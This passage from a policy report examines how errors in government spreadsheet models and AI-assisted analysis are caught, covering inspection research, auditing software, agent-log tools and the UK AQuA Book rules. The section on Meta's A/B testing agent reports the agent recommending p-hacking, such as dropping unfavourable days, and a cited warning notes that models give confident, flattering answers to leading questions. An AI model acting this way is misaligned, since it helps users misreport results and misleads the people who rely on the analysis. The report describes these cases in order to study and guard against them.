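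None of the agent experiments involved an official. The agents got their beliefs from a researcher's description and worked alone through a fixed number of rounds. Real officials might state no view, accept the first answer under deadline pressure, or show the work to a colleague who disagrees. They might also push the agents much harder than the researchers did. The questions were also unlike an official's usual work. Estimating the effect of immigration on attitudes to welfare leaves far more room for choice than forecasting next month's benefits caseload, and the forecast can soon be checked against the actual figure.

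The $1.68 therefore shows how cheap selective reporting has become, but it doesn't show how common it is. Departments could start to find out, because AI tools can keep a record of every request and every discarded result. An auditor could use that record to compare the figure in a ministerial briefing with the other figures the official saw.

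## Which checks catch a confident but wrong result?

Different errors need different checks. A record of every discarded result would show that an official ran ten forecasts and reported only the one with the lowest projected cost, but it would not show that 4,000 households had dropped out of the data. Some of the most useful checks need no statistical training, and a non-specialist can learn them on a model small enough to work through by hand.

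### A grant model with three errors

Suppose the ministry revises its insulation grant. The payment will now match the average price of a standard job, and a contractor will charge £50 to certify each insulated home. The official's new spreadsheet contains three errors:

- *Missing households.* The official matched the register of 40,000 eligible households to a list of postcodes, and the software dropped 4,000 households whose postcodes were not on the list.
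- *An old price.* The £500 payment comes from a price survey that is three years old. The same job now costs £550.
- *A wrong formula.* The spreadsheet multiplies the £50 certificate by all eligible households instead of only those that take up the grant.

| | Spreadsheet | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Households that take up the grant (60%) | 21,600 | 24,000 |
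| Payment per household | £500 | £550 |
| Total payments | £10.8 million | £13.2 million |
| Total certificates | £1.8 million | £1.2 million |
| Cost of the scheme | £12.6 million | £14.4 million |

The wrong formula raises the estimated cost while the other two errors lower it, so an official who corrected only the formula would get £11.9 million, which is further from the correct figure.

The easiest check is to compare the model's totals with the source. This would have exposed the pupils missing from England's school funding plan in 2023. Suppose a register lists 40,000 households but the official's spreadsheet has 36,000. Comparing the totals reveals the loss, and counting rows before and after each step shows where it happened, in this case at the postcode match. Both checks can fail if a match duplicates rows as well as dropping them. If 4,000 households disappeared and another 4,000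 appeared twice, the total would still be 40,000, and the official would have to count distinct addresses to notice.

To check units and price basis, the official writes next to each figure what it measures and which year's prices it uses. The payment is in prices from three years ago and the budget is in today's, so their price bases don't match. On the West Coast franchise, labelling figures this way might have stopped officials from mistaking amounts in 2010 prices for cash amounts.

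Setting an input to zero or an extreme value can expose a wrong formula. With take-up at zero, nobody gets a grant and the scheme should cost nothing, but the spreadsheet still shows £1.8 million for certificates because it includes one for every eligible household. The error stays hidden if take-up is set to 100%, because every eligible household then needs a certificate, or if the number of eligible households is set to zero, because the cost is then correctly zero.

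Finally, the official can make a rough estimate by hand, preferably before seeing the spreadsheet's answer. About 25,000 households at about £600 each comes to £15 million. The spreadsheet's figure is 16% lower, which the official could easily put down to rounding. The gap would be smaller if the hand estimate also used the old price. A rough estimate is better at catching large slips, such as a take-up of 6% instead of 60%, which would have cut the total to £2.9 million.

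| Check | Missing households | Old price | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare totals with the source | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Count rows at each step | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Check units and price basis | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Set take-up to zero | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Rough hand estimate | Probably missed | Probably missed | Probably missed |

The corrected £14.4 million still depends on 60% of households taking up the grant, and none of these checks tests that assumption. They also would not stop a minister from treating £14.4 million as the most the scheme could cost.

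The evidence for the five checks is mainly professional judgement and past failures that they would have exposed. Research on two of them is discouraging. Powell and colleagues changed the inputs in working spreadsheets and watched the outputs, expecting to find errors. They found few, partly because they often couldn't tell which numbers were inputs. Somebody who has just built a six-line grant model won't have that problem. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, a paper about spreadsheets under the American financial reporting law of that name, call checking whether results look reasonable a "whiskey cure", meaning a popular remedy that does not work. They cite two studies in which people were poor at finding errors this way, but still recommend doing it alongside other checks.

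### Reading every cell

Cell-by-cell inspection needs someone who can read formulas and knows what the model is meant to do. An inspector could find the wrong certificate formula, and might question the £500 after comparing it with current prices. The missing households would be harder to find, because every formula that uses the household data is correct.

Researchers usually test inspectors by planting errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many the inspectors find. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a company's payroll and expenses workbook and asked people to correct them. Aurigemma and Panko used errors that students had made by accident, and reported an experiment by Warren Anderson that compared people against auditing software. Panko and Ordway described an experiment by Panko in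 which people inspected a spreadsheet alone and then in groups of three.

| Experiment | Inspectors | Errors | Alone | In threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 65 spreadsheet users | 15 planted | 37% | Not tested |
| Aurigemma and Panko | Students | 97 accidental | 56% | Not tested |
| Bishop and McDaid | 34 students | 42 planted | 58% | 81%, calculated |
| Bishop and McDaid | 13 professionals | 42 planted | 72% | Not calculated |
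| Panko | Students | Planted | 63% | 83% |

Panko reports that, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people, a careful reader working alone catches 60% of errors on average and so misses about two in five.

More readers find more errors, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three people would together miss 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. Panko's groups missed 17%, probably because some errors are hard for everyone. According to Bishop and McDaid, those groups did better than individuals only because they pooled the errors that members had already found alone. Three colleagues could therefore inspect a model separately and combine their lists. Nobody in Bishop and McDaid's own experiment worked in a group, so their 81% is what groups of three students would have found by combining their lists perfectly.

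The benefit of experience is less clear. Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors, and their students corrected 63%. But in an earlier experiment that Panko describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Bishop and McDaid suspect the results differ because participants in the earlier experiment rated their own expertise.

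Even the professionals missed some obvious errors. One formula used a spending limit of 7,000, although instructions on the same sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only five of the 13 professionals corrected it, a smaller share than among the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, averaging no more than about 14 seconds each time. Another formula pointed to the wrong cell on a different sheet. Five professionals fixed it, but six more noticed a problem and put in a wrong correction, so a corrected model needs checking again.

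Thorough inspection is also slow. In a software study that Panko and Ordway cite, inspectors found faults in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial spreadsheet inspections take three to five people about 50 hours each. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which uses models to plan large environmental projects, began to require team inspections after its opponents found errors and caused it legal problems. Each of these inspections takes a few hundred hours. Few organisations go this far. A webcast poll asked finance professionals how their firms tested important spreadsheets. 73% said they looked at only some of the cells, and 2% said that several people checked every cell.

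A policy adviser who has no team to check a model may catch more errors by waiting before rereading it. In a proofreading experiment that Panko and Ordway describe, people who reread their own writing after 20 minutes found 59% of their word errors, while other readers found 76%. After two weeks, the writers found 83% and the other readers 68%. Few ministers will wait two weeks for a costing, and Panko and Ordway point out that nobody had tested this with spreadsheets.

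### Software that looks for errors

Auditing programs flag suspicious cells, such as one whose formula refers to a blank cell, and some also draw a map of the spreadsheet. How well they perform seems to depend on who made the errors.

In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010, first presented in 2001), Nixon and O'Hara tested auditing programs on a version of a real company's spreadsheet in which they had planted 17 errors. The best program, built by Customs and Excise, scored 84%, and the worst scored 27%. But Nixon had planted the errors and judged most of the programs, so he knew where to look. In Anderson's experiment, 11 programs scored an average of 27%, against 37% for people. The programs scored 82% on a number stored as text, which only 15% of people noticed, but 18% on a formula that left out a variable, which 58% of people found.

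Aurigemma and Panko got much worse results with students' accidental errors. They told five testers where all 97 errors were and asked whether each of two programs, Excel's built-in checker and Spreadsheet Professional, had usefully flagged each one. Only five of the 970 judgements were positive, all from the same tester. The judgements were not separate trials, because the testers all judged the same programs on the same errors, but the result is still very poor. Most of the errors were in the student's plan for the cell, so the formula looked normal. Software would probably pass the grant's certificate formula for the same reason.

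Software looked far more useful when Powell and colleagues audited 50 working spreadsheets. They found 44% of the errors by studying maps, which make it easy to spot problems such as a typed number in a column of formulas. Automated tests found another 34%, and reading the remaining formulas found 18%. The auditors used the software first, so its share includes easy errors that reading the formulas might also have caught, and nobody knows how many errors the whole audit missed. Nine out of ten flags from the automated tests were false alarms, and the tests still missed 64% of the cells that the auditors judged to be wrong.

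For *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed eight auditors at a large accountancy firm a presentation of another program, PerfectXL. Five liked its maps of a spreadsheet's structure, but only three were positive about its risk flags. One auditor said that if a sheet is green, "then it will be correct", which is a dangerous way to use software that misses so much. The study collected opinions and did not measure how many errors anybody found. Hermans had founded the company behind the program.

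### Rebuilding the model and testing the method

In an independent rebuild, a second person reproduces a result from the specification without seeing the first person's work. If the two totals differ, the builders can compare their versions line by line until they find the cause. Aurigemma and Panko point out that, for a complex spreadsheet, building another one may be the only way to learn what the answer should be. There is little evidence about how well this works. Panko lists two spreadsheets that an auditor reproduced in a financial modelling language, with errors in 2.2% and 2.5% of their cells.

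A second person rebuilding the grant model would very likely find the error in the certificate formula. They would find the missing households only if they started from the register rather than the matched file. They would repeat the old price if the specification listed it as £500.

A rebuild also repeats an unsuitable method. To test the method, a specialist can run it on artificial data with a known answer. In the job-training example, employment was already rising faster in the programme areas. The specialist could invent areas where the programme adds 2 points, on top of a trend that is 2 points a year faster than elsewhere. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of 4 points, which would show that the method had counted the faster trend as part of the programme's effect. However, this test can reveal only the problems that the specialist thought to include in the data.

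Known answers also help when somebody changes an old model. Panko and Ordway suggest saving the old model's results for a set of test inputs, then running the same inputs after the change to see whether any results changed that shouldn't have. They warn that people tend to choose test inputs that will make a model look right.

A placebo test looks for an effect where none can exist. The job-training programme began in year 4, so the analyst pretends it began in year 3. Between years 2 and 3, employment rose from 56% to 60% in the programme areas and from 60% to 62% in the comparison areas. The method finds a 2-point "effect" before the programme started, so the original estimate of 4 points looks doubtful.

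An analysis can pass one placebo test and still be wrong. In Ashton's example of the reading programme, the state changed its school test in the same year that 30 districts adopted the programme. A placebo test using a false start date a year earlier would show no jump, so the analysis would pass. The analyst would discover the error only by looking at districts that never adopted the programme, where scores had jumped too. The argument for placebo tests and artificial data rests on logic. Both need somebody who can tell which effects are impossible and which problems are likely, a judgement that a non-specialist lacks.

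### Repeated runs and a second model

An official who uses an AI agent can repeat the same request in fresh sessions and compare the answers. This catches errors that occur in only some runs. For example, if an agent fails to load one of the data files in 20% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of disagreeing, which would give the official a reason to look closer.

Repeated runs won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. An agent that reads £500 as today's price, for instance, will probably do so in every session. An official who uses repeated runs as a check should also report every answer instead of choosing one.

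A second model from another company may make different mistakes, though models from two companies have produced the same wrong number. The wording of the official's question also matters. Ashton warns that a model may answer "does my data meet the assumptions?" with a confident yes, because the question suggests that the user wants that answer. She recommends asking an adversarial reviewer, human or AI, to find where an analysis is confidently wrong.

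The reviewer also needs the full record of the work, which Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the chosen analysis, as in Miao and colleagues' experiment, can't know that the agent ran 99 others.

AI reviewers are less proven at finding faults in whole workbooks. The models tested in *SpreadsheetBench 2* fully repaired few of the faulty workbooks, and no commercial spreadsheet product beat the best model on the full benchmark. The top product, Claude for Excel, got 15.4% of the tasks right, though these included building spreadsheet models and charts as well as making repairs. Newer products probably do better.

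### A log that people can read

Software has to log every attempt automatically, because people rarely volunteer this information. Ashton cites a study of 5.2 million academic papers, which found that 70% of journals had a policy on AI use but only 0.1% of papers published since 2023 disclosed any. Some of the other authors presumably didn't use AI, but others must have used it without disclosing it.

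Raw logs are long and hard to follow. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested whether a clearer version of the logs would help people supervise an AI agent. They divided 15 people from fields including finance, architecture and computer science into three groups of five. Each person had two prediction tasks, such as forecasting sales or identifying customers likely to leave, and 30 minutes for each. To succeed, they had to get the agent to produce a working analysis with suitable data preparation, a suitable model and a proper test of that model.

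One group saw the agent's raw log. A second saw layered summaries of the agent's work, with warnings about suspicious steps. The third used MUSE, which organises the log by stage of analysis and gives similar warnings. Its users could also ask about a step, have the system check a result or choose from suggested repairs.

| What participants saw | Successful tasks | Successful tasks, novices only | Average time |
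|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 26 minutes |
| Layered summaries and warnings | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 19 minutes |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 17 minutes |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that experts and novices took similar amounts of time, but individual results show a clearer difference in success. The six people with long training in computer science or experience of building agents succeeded at all 12 of their tasks, even with raw logs. All seven failures came from the nine novices. With so few people, some of the gap could be luck, but it suggests that a department can't meet a non-specialist's need for oversight by saving a raw log.

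The study provides less evidence about catching confident errors. All seven failures lasted the full 30 minutes, so nobody accepted a wrong analysis and finished early. MUSE users trusted their results much more than people who saw the layered summaries, although both groups succeeded equally often. MUSE users also fixed an average of 2.8 warnings each, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Participants were most likely to act on warnings with an obvious fix, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. They mostly left alone the warnings that required knowledge of the subject, such as what a column meant. An official who knows the scheme might do better with those, but the study didn't test this.

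### An agent too eager to help

Meta has described what happened when its staff used an AI agent to interpret A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment removes many of the problems that affect policy evaluations, but it doesn't stop people from searching for a result they like.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended forms of p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some staff asked for this directly. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the new version had a statistically significant effect. A four-week experiment contains 22 overlapping 7-day periods. Another employee asked the agent to find valid reasons for removing a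 date that was preventing a significant result.

Meta tried several remedies:

- The agent chooses which analysis to run, but fixed programs calculate every number it reports.
- A shared report must follow a template. The system rejects it if a section is empty or if a table doesn't link to a calculated result.
- The agent can consult only documents that Meta's experts have approved, because outdated and contradictory ones made its answers worse.
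- Auditors look through finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, for data removed after the results were known, and for experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results.
- Decisions to launch a product should depend on the measures, success criteria and duration that the team set before the experiment began.

Fixed programs prevent invented numbers and wrong arithmetic but not selective reporting, since a program will correctly calculate the effect for whichever seven days the user prefers. Only the audits and the criteria set in advance address it, and Daley and colleagues give no figures on whether either has reduced it. They did test the templates, which made repeated reports more consistent. The agent was right noticeably less often when it answered questions on a forum, where no template applied. This suggests that templates may also improve accuracy,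 but the forum questions may have been harder.

When asked about a strange result, the agent found in ten minutes that the system had been counting some data twice, a problem that would otherwise have taken a day to solve.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Ashton's proposed remedy, the Analysis Contract, also relies on decisions made before anybody sees a result. It applies to questions of cause and effect, such as whether a programme created jobs, so it would not have helped with the grant costing. The official has to meet three conditions before asking an AI to run anything:

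1. *Method-data contract.* Write down what the method needs from the data. Each requirement is a "stop", which rules out the analysis as planned, a "flag", which calls for extra tests, or a "branch", which leads to further requirements.
2. *Data audit.* Check that the data meet those requirements, including who produced them and whether any definitions changed. The most important step is to plot the raw figures.
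3. *Pre-commitment statement.* Choose one main analysis, state what result would make it untrustworthy, and promise to disclose every version tried. The team must also say whether it has a stake in the answer.

For the job-training programme, the first condition would require several years of data from before the programme and a comparison group. The second would produce a chart showing that the programme areas were already catching up. Under the third, the official would have promised in advance to distrust the estimate if the chart showed this, and so could not present the 4 points as the programme's effect without breaking that promise. The first two conditions address method-data mismatch, and the third addresses selective reporting and weak results that look authoritative.

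Ashton designed the contract for places where no specialist is involved and argues that non-experts can answer its questions, but has not yet tested this in the field. The detailed checklists cover only difference-in-differences with American health insurance data, so an official using another method or dataset would need someone to adapt them. A non-specialist might also fill in the form correctly without understanding the chart.

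Ashton doesn't expect the promise to hold on its own. In an organisation that rewards good news, people will find reasons to revise a plan that threatens to produce bad news. She therefore wants a record of every attempt and a check by someone other than the analyst. For routine work, a colleague could look over the contract and the results. When more is at stake, the reviewer should be a methods specialist outside the analyst's reporting line. A policy adviser who costs schemes alone has no such reviewer unless the department provides one.

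## Who has to approve a model, and do the rules reach non-specialists?

On paper, every official in a British department who produces analysis must have somebody else check it, however small the piece of work. This requirement comes from *The AQuA Book* (2025), by the Government Analysis Function, which is the main guide to checking government analysis. The book states it with "shall", the word the government uses for requirements that apply in all circumstances.

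### From the Macpherson review to the AQuA Book

The rules grew out of the collapse of the West Coast rail competition. In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to find out how departments checked their models. HM Treasury published the Macpherson review the following March. Departments reported just under 500 business-critical models. Developers had tested nearly all of them, and colleagues had reviewed nearly all, but only about a third had ever had a formal audit.

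The review recommended that specialists develop, use and check every business-critical model, and that one senior person answer for each model throughout its life. This "senior responsible owner" could come from a policy background. Owners had to satisfy themselves that the checks were adequate and that users knew the model's limitations, but they did not have to understand every formula. If an owner could not sign off a model, nobody was to use it until its problems were fixed.

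These recommendations covered only business-critical models. The review let departments decide how far to apply them to other models, so a policy adviser's small costing could fall outside them.

The Treasury published the first AQuA Book in 2015. Fifteen people from across government revised it in 2025, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). The new edition covers every type of analysis, including work that uses AI.

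### Four roles and a sliding scale

The Government Analysis Function divides the work between four roles. In the insulation grant example, they might go to these people:

| Role | What the person does | In the grant example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis, agrees the approach and accepts the result | The team leader who wants to know the cost |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the analysis, and checks it | The policy adviser |
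| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's checks, adds others and reports errors | A colleague who had no part in building the model |
| Approver | Confirms that the checking was adequate | A deputy director |

On a quick or simple job, one person can take several roles, but the analyst can never also be the assurer, so even the smallest costing needs two people. The assurer doesn't have to belong to an analytical profession, but reviewers are supposed to be skilled and competent as well as independent.

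How much the assurer checks depends on the risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with the damage it would do. Complex or untried methods need more checking, as do analyses that a decision depends on heavily. For a simple, low-risk model, the analyst's own tests and a colleague's review may be enough. A complex model behind a major decision may also need an external audit. Analysts can seldom reduce the damage an error would cause, so the extra checks work by making errors less likely.

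When time is short, the analyst should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which risks remain. Separate guidance covers urgent work, where the need for an answer may outweigh the risk of a poor one.

A sliding scale makes sense, because a minor costing doesn't need months of checking. But the analyst and commissioner have to judge the risk early, and people who build spreadsheets tend to be overconfident, as Panko's participants were. An official who is just as confident will rate the risk as low and ask for the lightest check.

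### The grant goes through the process

Because of three errors, the adviser's spreadsheet from the previous section put the cost of the grant at £12.6 million instead of the correct £14.4 million. Suppose the team leader has a budget of £13 million.

At the scoping stage, the adviser and the team leader agree what the figure is for, when they need it and how accurate it has to be. The budget is so tight that an error of £1 million would matter, so they ask for more than a quick look.

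At the design stage, the adviser writes down how the model will work and where each number will come from. Analysts should keep a log that explains and dates each assumption. An entry for the £500 payment would show that the figure came from a three-year-old price survey, and the assurer would have a good chance of noticing the survey's age.

During the analysis, the adviser compares the household total with the register and finds that 4,000 households are missing. The assurer reviews this work, runs some further tests, and finds the mistake in the certificate formula by setting take-up to zero.

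Before sign-off, the adviser describes the checks and the remaining limitations in a short assurance statement. The 60% take-up rate is still an assumption. The scheme would cost £10.8 million at 45% take-up and £18 million at 75%. The deputy director reviews the evidence, and the team leader learns that £13 million probably won't be enough.

This is how the process should work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find all three errors. The AQuA Book describes types of check, and people choose which ones to use. An assurer who read only the formulas could easily miss the lost households.

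### What if nobody announces the model?

Now suppose neither the adviser nor the team leader has heard of the AQuA Book. The team leader asks for a figure on Thursday afternoon. The adviser builds the spreadsheet with an AI assistant and at five o'clock emails back a cost of £12.6 million.

The UK Government's standard for analysis covers work by anyone in government, "whether they are an analyst or not". Under the standard, the team leader is a commissioner and the adviser is an analyst, though neither of them knows it. They have also broken the rule that somebody else must check the work.

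It is hard to see what would bring this to anyone's attention. In both the standard and the AQuA Book, the process starts when a commissioner and an analyst discuss what they need, and each stage leads to the next. None of the stages is designed to find a model whose builder skipped the first one. The other safeguards are unlikely to catch it either:

- Every department has a senior officer who must ensure that its analysis complies with the standard, but that person can't check a spreadsheet nobody has mentioned.
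- Registers list business-critical models, and a £12.6 million costing would probably not qualify.
- The Treasury examines business cases for new spending above a department's delegated limit, but it doesn't routinely examine the models behind them. A small grant may not reach the limit anyway.
- External auditors usually arrive after the department has spent the money.

The adviser's work will therefore be checked only if someone in the team thinks to ask. Non-specialists have the same duty as analysts but are less likely to know about it.

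The guidance does little to tell non-specialists whether the rules apply to them. The Government Analysis Function hopes that people from all backgrounds will use the AQuA Book, but its list of those who carry out analysis includes actuaries and statisticians, not policy officials. It recommends a separate guide to policy professionals, which helps them ask analysts the right questions. That guide is more useful for commissioning analysis than for building a model. By contrast, the Treasury wrote its guide to evaluation, the Magenta Book, for policy and delivery staff as well as analysts, according to Dunton (2026), in *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book*.

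The rules are also weaker than the word "shall" suggests. Under the government standard, departments "should" follow the AQuA Book's detailed guidance, where "should" marks a recommendation they can depart from if they explain why. That guidance includes the strict requirement for a separate assurer.

### What the rules say about AI

The Government Analysis Function treats most AI as a "black box", a system whose inner workings people cannot see or easily explain. The commissioner and analyst should discuss at the start whether such a model is suitable. The analyst should hold back some data to test it, and subject experts should check its output. The approver has to confirm that somebody has addressed the ethical issues and other risks.

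This works for a department that trains a model to flag suspicious benefit claims. It is less helpful to an adviser who asks an assistant to write a spreadsheet. Although the assistant is a black box, anyone can open the spreadsheet and read its formulas, so an assurer can check it like any other. The AQuA Book has little specific advice for a user who cannot understand what the assistant has written. This may be partly because, as the Government Actuary's Department notes, large language models improved significantly after the book's revision began.

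The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, gives more direct advice in *Using AI for analysis in GOV.UK*. The guidelines tell staff to check all AI work thoroughly and disclose that they used AI. They add that staff may do best not to use AI for unfamiliar tasks, because they might be unable to check the results. The guidelines cover only analysis for GOV.UK. GDS last reviewed them in May 2025, and their next review was due that November.

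This cautious advice would rule out some of the tasks where AI helps most. In the BCG trial, consultants who had never written code cleaned data far better with ChatGPT, and could recognise a correct result without understanding the code. An official can likewise compare totals or count rows in a file that an assistant has processed. Whether a task is unfamiliar is therefore a poor criterion, and whether the official can check the output in some other way is probably a better one.

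Officials may not be good at judging this themselves, since the BCG consultants still overrated GPT-4 after hours of using it. A competent assurer would help here too, because an official who can't check the work has much less reason to avoid the tool if a colleague can.

Central guidance is still changing. A UK Government summary (2026) lists AI among six areas of the Magenta Book with substantive updates in May 2026.

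### Do departments follow the rules?

The best evidence on compliance is the National Audit Office's 2022 study, which came out before the revised AQuA Book. The auditors surveyed 17 departments, and all replied. They also examined 12 case studies in four departments, interviewing the people who had built, checked, owned and used the models. They then searched for public information about 75 business-critical models, a quarter of those on the four departments' registers.

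Every case-study model had been approved for use, but some did not meet their own department's standards for checking. Departments could not always provide an agreed definition of a model's purpose, or evidence that its data and calculations suited that purpose.

The independence of reviewers was a particular problem. The second reviewers worked in the same team as the analysts for every case-study model at DWP and for most models at HMRC and the education department. Some of these reviewers had no part in developing or running the model, but others had no real separation from that work. Departments blamed a shortage of skilled people and gaps in documentation that made models hard for outsiders to follow.

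Under the Treasury's rules, transparency should be the norm for all models. The auditors found no public information about 45 of the 75 models they searched for. Departments had published the outputs of 24, the assumptions behind 14 and details of the uncertainty in four. They had published none of the models themselves.

Every department kept a register, but the auditors estimated that there were at least six definitions of "business-critical". Only nine departments had published an updated register since 2013, and only four had done so since January 2017. The 2021 survey counted 962 models, nearly double the Macpherson review's total, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Only the earlier one included models owned by arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Changes in what departments chose to count may also explain part of the rise.

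Of the 15 departments with arm's-length bodies, 14 also left those bodies to check their own models. The business department relied on the energy regulator Ofgem to estimate overpayments in a renewable heating scheme and did not review the estimate. The department was unaware of weaknesses in the sample and assumptions, so it could not reliably say how much it had overpaid.

Nobody was in charge of the system as a whole. The Treasury had published the AQuA Book but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it and did not know how far departments followed modelling standards. The Analysis Function had no routine way to monitor departments. It had received £1.3 million for all its work in 2020–21, and asked for £4.9 million to pay for 71 staff the following year. The Treasury changed the scope of that year's spending review because of the pandemic and never considered the bid.

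Some departments did much better. The business department gave each model a score for quality assurance and expected business-critical ones to reach at least 90%. At HMRC, a team independently reviewed a small sample of the department's most important models every year.

None of this directly measures how non-specialists behave. The auditors chose only business-critical models, and professional analysts or outside experts had built every one in the case studies. An adviser's team would probably do worse than these results suggest, because it has no register or modelling team and may not know the rules exist. It might do better, though, because a small costing is easier to check than a forecast of student loans.

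### What happened after the audit

In May 2022 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that no single body was responsible for upholding modelling standards. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2022), the government accepted the committee's recommendations on modelling. It said the Analysis Function would finish a self-assessment framework that summer, and departments would use it to identify improvements by the end of the financial year. The Treasury would train its staff to find out whether other departments had properly checked the model outputs that the Treasury used.

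Some of the government's commitments were weaker than the committee's requests. The committee wanted the Treasury to make departments routinely present a range of plausible outcomes instead of a single estimate. The government agreed, but the only action it described was adding material on uncertainty to the finance profession's standard and, where appropriate, its self-assessment tool.

The committee had also asked for clear principles on publishing models and registers. The government promised these by summer 2022. In November 2022, Ian Diamond, who headed the Analysis Function, told the committee that the date was a mistake and should have been summer 2023 (Diamond, 2022). The 2025 AQuA Book contains such principles. Departments should publish a list of business-critical models at least once a year, but they can leave out a model for reasons such as national security or the policy still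 being under development. The second exception could cover many of the costings that ministers use to choose between options.

Self-assessment can show a department where its checks are weak, but it relies on the department to grade itself honestly. It also can't cover models that the people filling in the form don't know about.

The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023), a guide for departments' audit committees, repeated the 2022 study's finding that significant weaknesses remained, so it was not new evidence that the government had failed to act. In January 2026 the auditors published lessons from their audits of about 500 public bodies. According to *NAO review of audits finds common issues across government* (Markson, 2026), they found recurring problems with IT controls and with the quality of data and reporting. Bad data can ruin a model, but these findings don't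 show how often anyone checks one. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 survey, so it is unclear how well departments follow the new AQuA Book.

### Rules with money attached

Britain has been tougher about evaluation, which means finding out whether a policy achieved its aims. When the Treasury set departments' budgets in 2021, it attached evaluation conditions, and a joint Treasury and Cabinet Office unit tracked whether departments met them. If a department didn't, the Treasury could withhold money or reduce the amount the department could spend without approval.

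The Treasury never had to impose sanctions to get departments to meet their evaluation commitments. *Treasury gets departments to meet evaluation commitments without sanctions* (Markson, 2023) reports that every department had met the core conditions by December 2023, some after extra time. The Treasury had no similar leverage over modelling when the National Audit Office examined it in 2022, because departments did not have to follow the AQuA Book to get a budget or an investment approved.

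Similar conditions might improve the checking of large models. They would help less with small ones, because the Treasury can tell when a promised evaluation is missing but not when a policy adviser has built an unchecked spreadsheet. Meeting a condition also doesn't prove that the evaluation was good.

Australia relies more on publishing results. The Australian Treasury's *Strengthening evaluation* (2026), a plan of action to 2030, lets each public body decide how to carry it out. An annual survey tracks progress, and department heads receive the results before they are published. This plan also concerns evaluation, so it is only a partial comparison. British departments have similar freedom over how they check models, but in 2022 no central body routinely tracked what they did. A published survey would at least show whether the position had improved since then.

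### Who should be allowed to build models?

One response to the gap in the rules would be to let only specialists build models. The organisations that spoke to Macpherson's team repeatedly said that nothing could replace expertise and experience, and one thought it took 10,000 hours to become an expert. The BCG trial partly supports this view. Even with ChatGPT, consultants did clearly worse than data scientists on statistics and prediction. Letting non-specialists build models may also increase the number of analyses that need checking, since some officials in the Department for Business and Trade's trial used Copilot for tasks they would not otherwise have attempted.

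Specialists make serious mistakes too, as the error in England's school funding plan showed. Restricting model-building to them would probably reduce the error rate, but somebody would still have to check their work.

The main argument for open access is that departments have too few specialists even to review their most important models. Hiring more would be difficult. UK Parliament's *Government services* raised the concern that uncompetitive pay made it hard to recruit senior specialists with scarce skills, such as digital skills. If every small costing had to wait for an analyst, some would arrive after the minister had decided.

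Opponents of restriction also worry that officials would carry on in secret. Re:State's survey showed that unofficial use of AI is already common, but did not show that restrictions cause it. Testing that would require comparing similar departments with different rules, or one department before and after a ban.

A compromise is to let anyone build a model but require a competent person to check it before the team shares the figure. This could make better use of analysts' time. For example, if a costing took seven hours to build and two to check, an analyst working 35 hours a week could build five or check 17. The advantage would disappear if the models were so badly documented that checking one took as long as rebuilding it.

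Training could increase the number of people who can check models. The energy department runs "quality assurance colleges" open to staff across government. Participants examine a deliberately sabotaged model, and afterwards they can help check models in policy areas that have no assurer. The Government Analysis Function presents the colleges as good practice but gives no figures on how many errors participants find before or after the course. Experiments on spreadsheet inspection have produced conflicting results on how much experience helps, so the effect of the training would be worth measuring.

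Departments could also place analysts inside policy teams, where they might hear about a costing that a register would miss. HM Treasury's reviewers saw some organisations embed their specialists and others keep them in a separate team, and concluded that there was no right answer. A lot depended on whether the organisation could keep experienced staff. Embedding can also weaken independence, because an analyst who shares the team's deadline and wants its policy to succeed may be reluctant to delay the briefing.

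Registers help departments keep track of the models they know about. The education department updated its register almost in real time in 2021, while HMRC updated its own once a year. Extending registers to every small spreadsheet would create a lot of paperwork, and officials who don't know the rules well would be the least likely to fill it in.

An estimate in a briefing may be easier to find than the model that produced it. The Macpherson review recommended that important advice based on a business-critical model should summarise the checks behind it. Departments could extend this to any estimate in a ministerial briefing, with one line naming the person who checked it. If the line were blank, readers would ask why, even if nobody had told them about the model. Somebody would have to check occasionally that the line was true, since in the West Coast competition the papers for senior officials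 wrongly described how the department had set First's loan.
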